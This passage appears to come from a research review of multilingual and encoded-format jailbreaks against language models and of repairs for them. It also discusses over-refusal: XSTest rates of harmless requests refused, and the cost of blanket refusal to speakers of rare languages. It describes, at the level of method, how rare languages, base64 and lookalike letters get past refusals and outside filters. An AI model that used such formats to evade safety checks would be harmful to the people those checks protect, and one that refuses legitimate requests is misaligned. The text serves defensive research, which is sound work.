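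This isn't conclusive evidence about where the unsafe answers come from. Training taught the models a new way to refuse, so their refusals would look unlike the old model's activity whatever caused the unsafe answers. The selection also has larger drawbacks than the researchers' phrase "minimal loss in utility" suggests. The models had to write eight answers instead of one, and scores fell by 7.6% on a mathematics test and 11.4% on a knowledge test. Still, if old behaviour persists even on English jailbreak prompts, it may well persist in formats that the safety reasoning never covered.

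### Safe thoughts and unsafe answers

A model can also reach the right conclusion in its reasoning and then fail to act on it. Wang and colleagues noticed this in early experiments, where their model criticized its own reasoning and scored it for safety but sometimes still failed to refuse. *ACTR* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-12B, which often reason in English regardless of the prompt's language.

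On MultiJail, Qwen gave an unsafe answer after safe reasoning for less than 0.5% of English prompts, 5.7% of Bengali ones and 6.7% of Nepali ones. On a second benchmark, the rates were zero in English and 14.0% in Nepali. The researchers then replaced the model's reasoning about each non-English prompt with its reasoning about the English version. This barely changed the average rate of unsafe answers in six languages, which went from 16.1% to 16.0% for Qwen and from 8.4% to 8.0% for Gemma, so poor reasoning was probably not the main problem.

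The mismatch explains only part of the failures, though. Qwen gave unsafe answers to 27.6% of the Nepali prompts on MultiJail, and about a quarter of those answers (6.7% of prompts) followed safe reasoning. For Gemma in Bengali, the share was 60%. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which unsafe thoughts were the main cause of unsafe answers. Both problems seem to exist, and their relative size depends on the model and the language.

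To repair the mismatch, Zhang, Yu and colleagues looked for small groups of weights that strongly affect the answer when the model reasons first but not when it answers directly. Disabling these weights in Qwen raised the rate of unsafe answers on MultiJail from 15.5% to 31.1%, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen weights had almost no effect. They then trained only the selected weights with reinforcement learning, rewarding any answer that agreed with the model's reasoning, whether or not the answer was safe. This made the answers safer because the reasoning was usually safe, but a model with unsafe reasoning could earn the same reward for harmful answers that matched it.

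Training used six languages. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers in four others.

| Language | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 62.9 | 1.3 | 8.3 | 3.5 |
| Javanese | 12.7 | 0.6 | 10.8 | 8.6 |
| Bulgarian | 11.8 | 1.0 | 10.8 | 5.4 |
| Vietnamese | 6.7 | 2.2 | 7.6 | 5.1 |

The repair carried over to every unseen language, though only slightly for Gemma in Javanese. Qwen's 1.3% result in Swahili is hard to interpret. Qin and colleagues reported failures on 94.9% of Swahili prompts for the same model and benchmark because they counted unusable answers as failures. If the 1.3% leaves out garbled text, some of the improvement might be that the answers look more harmless without making more sense.

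A comparison in the same study shows why repairs need to be tested on harmless requests. The researchers trained randomly chosen weights in the same way as the selected ones. On MultiJail, this worked almost as well for Qwen, with 1.9% unsafe answers compared with 1.6% for the selected weights. The two approaches differed more clearly on XSTest, a benchmark of safe requests with alarming wording and their unsafe counterparts.

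| Model and training | Safe requests refused | Unsafe requests refused | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, none | 4.4% | 77.0% | 72.6 |
| Qwen, random weights | 52.0% | 86.0% | 34.0 |
| Qwen, selected weights | 6.4% | 89.5% | 83.1 |
| Gemma, none | 4.8% | 82.0% | 77.2 |
| Gemma, random weights | 46.8% | 83.0% | 36.2 |
| Gemma, selected weights | 4.8% | 89.0% | 84.2 |

Training random weights made both models refuse about half of the safe requests in XSTest. The tests with harmful prompts had not revealed this problem. XSTest is in English, so it is still unknown whether the selected weights avoid the same problem in Swahili or Javanese.

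There are also broader doubts about reasoning as a repair. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) argues that safety decisions in current reasoning models may involve much less deliberation than their written reasoning suggests, and that training can produce reasoning that merely sounds safety-minded. Such a model might decide from how a request looks and write its reasons afterwards. Written rules would then carry over to new formats no better than plain refusals do. The language of the reasoning could matter too. BlueDot's blog post *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* suggests translating the reasoning in safety examples as well as the prompts, because a model trained to reason about safety in English may later have to do so in another language. The post offers this as an interpretation of its results.

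### Decoding before answering

A developer can also tell the model to convert a request into plain text before answering it. This needs no training on the format, so it should work in any format the model can decode, including ones nobody has listed. In Bin Safi's tests, decoding first usually increased refusals, closing up to 79% of the gap in refusals.

A simple model shows what limits the benefit. Suppose that a model refuses a share q of harmful requests in plain text but only q₀ in some format, and that it decodes a share r of them correctly. If it treats those as plain text and the rest as before, its new refusal rate is

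r q + (1 − r) q₀

With q = 95%, q₀ = 25% and r = 80%, the rate rises to 81%, which closes 80% of the gap. Under these assumptions, the share closed always equals r. Decoding first therefore works well for a model that can read a format but doesn't use what it reads, and poorly for a model that reads the format badly.

The assumptions will sometimes fail. After the model decodes a request, the encoded text and any instructions around it remain in the conversation and may still influence the model. A user can also tell the model not to decode anything. Developers could avoid both problems by having a separate copy of the model decode the request and pass on only the plain text for a safety check. This makes every request slower and more expensive, unless the system first identifies which ones need decoding.

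Decoding text first could also reduce needless refusals if a model refuses harmless text mainly because it looks strange. Adding harmless requests to Bin Safi's experiment would be almost enough to test this.

### Recalibrating a weak signal

If a model detects harm in a rare language too weakly to trigger a refusal, a developer can lower the threshold for that language. Aziz and colleagues needed only one to four examples per language to recalibrate the threshold.

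A few examples can be enough because there is very little to learn. In the earlier example of a language where harmful prompts score about 8 and harmless ones about 0, lowering the threshold from 50 to 4 would catch nearly all the harmful prompts. If individual scores vary by about 1, the average of four prompts is typically off by only 0.5, which is accurate enough to set a threshold between the two groups.

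The underlying direction carries over to new formats, but recalibration has to be repeated for each one with its own examples. The system also has to recognize which language or format it is reading before it can apply the right threshold. Because the direction is reused, each additional repair takes little work. A program can supply the examples for an encoding, and a fluent speaker could write four sentences in a few minutes.

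The method fails where there is no usable signal to adjust, so it may not help with the rarest languages or with ciphers that a model decodes too late. Detecting harm doesn't guarantee a refusal, as Qwen2.5-7B's results in Amharic showed, but a developer could still use the score to block the request outside the model. Recalibration requires access to the model's activations, so developers and people who run open models can use it, but ordinary customers can't.

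### Filters that can read what the model reads

A filter outside the model can stop a harmful request that the model would have answered, but only if the filter can read it. For a filter, safety-capability parity therefore means reading every format at least as well as the model does. An attacker needs only one format that the model reads well and the filter doesn't, so a good average isn't enough. Zhang and colleagues note in their study of lookalike letters that other researchers got past prompt filters in commercial use with encodings the filters could not decode.

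Many filters are far from working equally well even across ordinary languages. *MrGuard* (2025) describes most existing filters as centred on English, and lists WildGuard as trained on 86,800 examples, all in English. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) presents a small filter that needs little compute and should in principle work in any language, but the paper's main tests are in English and it leaves other languages to future work.

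Parity is expensive because reading rare formats tends to take a large model. The two guards that missed almost everything in base64 have 7 or 8 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) assesses the performance in several languages of open safety classifiers whose names indicate about 120 and 20 billion parameters. If a filter has to be as capable as a frontier model and reason before deciding, checking a request could cost as much as answering it.

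A developer can reduce this cost by using the able filter only where it is needed. Noticing that text is unusual is much easier than reading it. Suppose that a cheap check costs 1% as much as an answer and flags 4% of requests, and that the able filter costs as much as an answer. The total extra cost is

1% + 4% × 100% = 5%

instead of 100% for sending everything to the able filter. The cheap check then becomes the weak point, because a format that it mistakes for ordinary text never reaches the better filter.

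Another option is a probe on the protected model's activations. The probe uses what the model has already decoded, so it does not have to decode the input itself. It should carry over to new formats better than an outside filter does, provided that the signs of harm in the activations look similar across formats. The results for rare languages suggest that they often do, though the signs are weaker.

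A filter on answers has an easier task when the model replies in plain language, since it can judge the reply without understanding the request. It needs to match the model's ability only in the formats that the model can write. There may be fewer of these than formats the model can read, since models generally encoded base64 less well than they decoded it, but a user can still ask for the answer in a disguised form. A cautious system would check both requests and answers. Even a filter that matches the model's ability can give the wrong verdict, because it can detect harm internally and still label the request safe.

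Every filter also needs to be tested for false alarms in the formats it is supposed to handle. Zhang and colleagues point out that a filter tested only on ordinary harmless text could block every harmless request written in a particular encoding without its developers noticing.

### The cost of refusing everything

The simplest repair is to refuse anything in an unusual format, but a system that does this in one format may not do it in another. It doesn't need to understand the request, but it does need to recognize the format as unusual. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, refused nearly everything written in lookalike letters but not in bold mathematical ones.

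Whether it is worth the cost depends on who uses the format. Let p be the share of requests in a format that are harmful, H the average damage that refusing a harmful one prevents, and C the average cost of refusing a harmless one. Blanket refusal does more good than harm only if

pH > (1 − p)C

If half of all requests in lookalike letters were harmful, the benefit of preventing one harmful answer (H) would only have to exceed the harm of one needless refusal (C). If one Arabizi request in a thousand were harmful, H would have to be more than 999 times C. These shares are invented, and nobody seems to have published real ones, but the real shares must differ greatly between formats. H is also smaller than it may look, because many of the answers a model gives in a format it reads badly are useless, and a determined attacker who meets a refusal can switch to another format.

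C varies too. A programmer who pastes in base64 can decode it with a free tool and try again. Many people type to friends in Arabizi, and some of them may be slow or uncomfortable writing in Arabic script. A person who speaks only Igbo can't ask again in another language. The people who lose most from blanket refusal are often those whose languages the models already handle worst, and they may be asking about health or legal rights.

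A developer could reasonably have the model refuse all text in lookalike letters, at least until a better repair is ready, but the same policy would be hard to defend for Arabizi. For formats in between, the model could restate the request in plain language as best it can and ask whether that is correct before answering. An honest user then has to send one extra message, but the request is now in a form that safety training covers. If the model can't produce a sensible reading, it can say so, which is more useful than a refusal that implies the user asked for something wrong.
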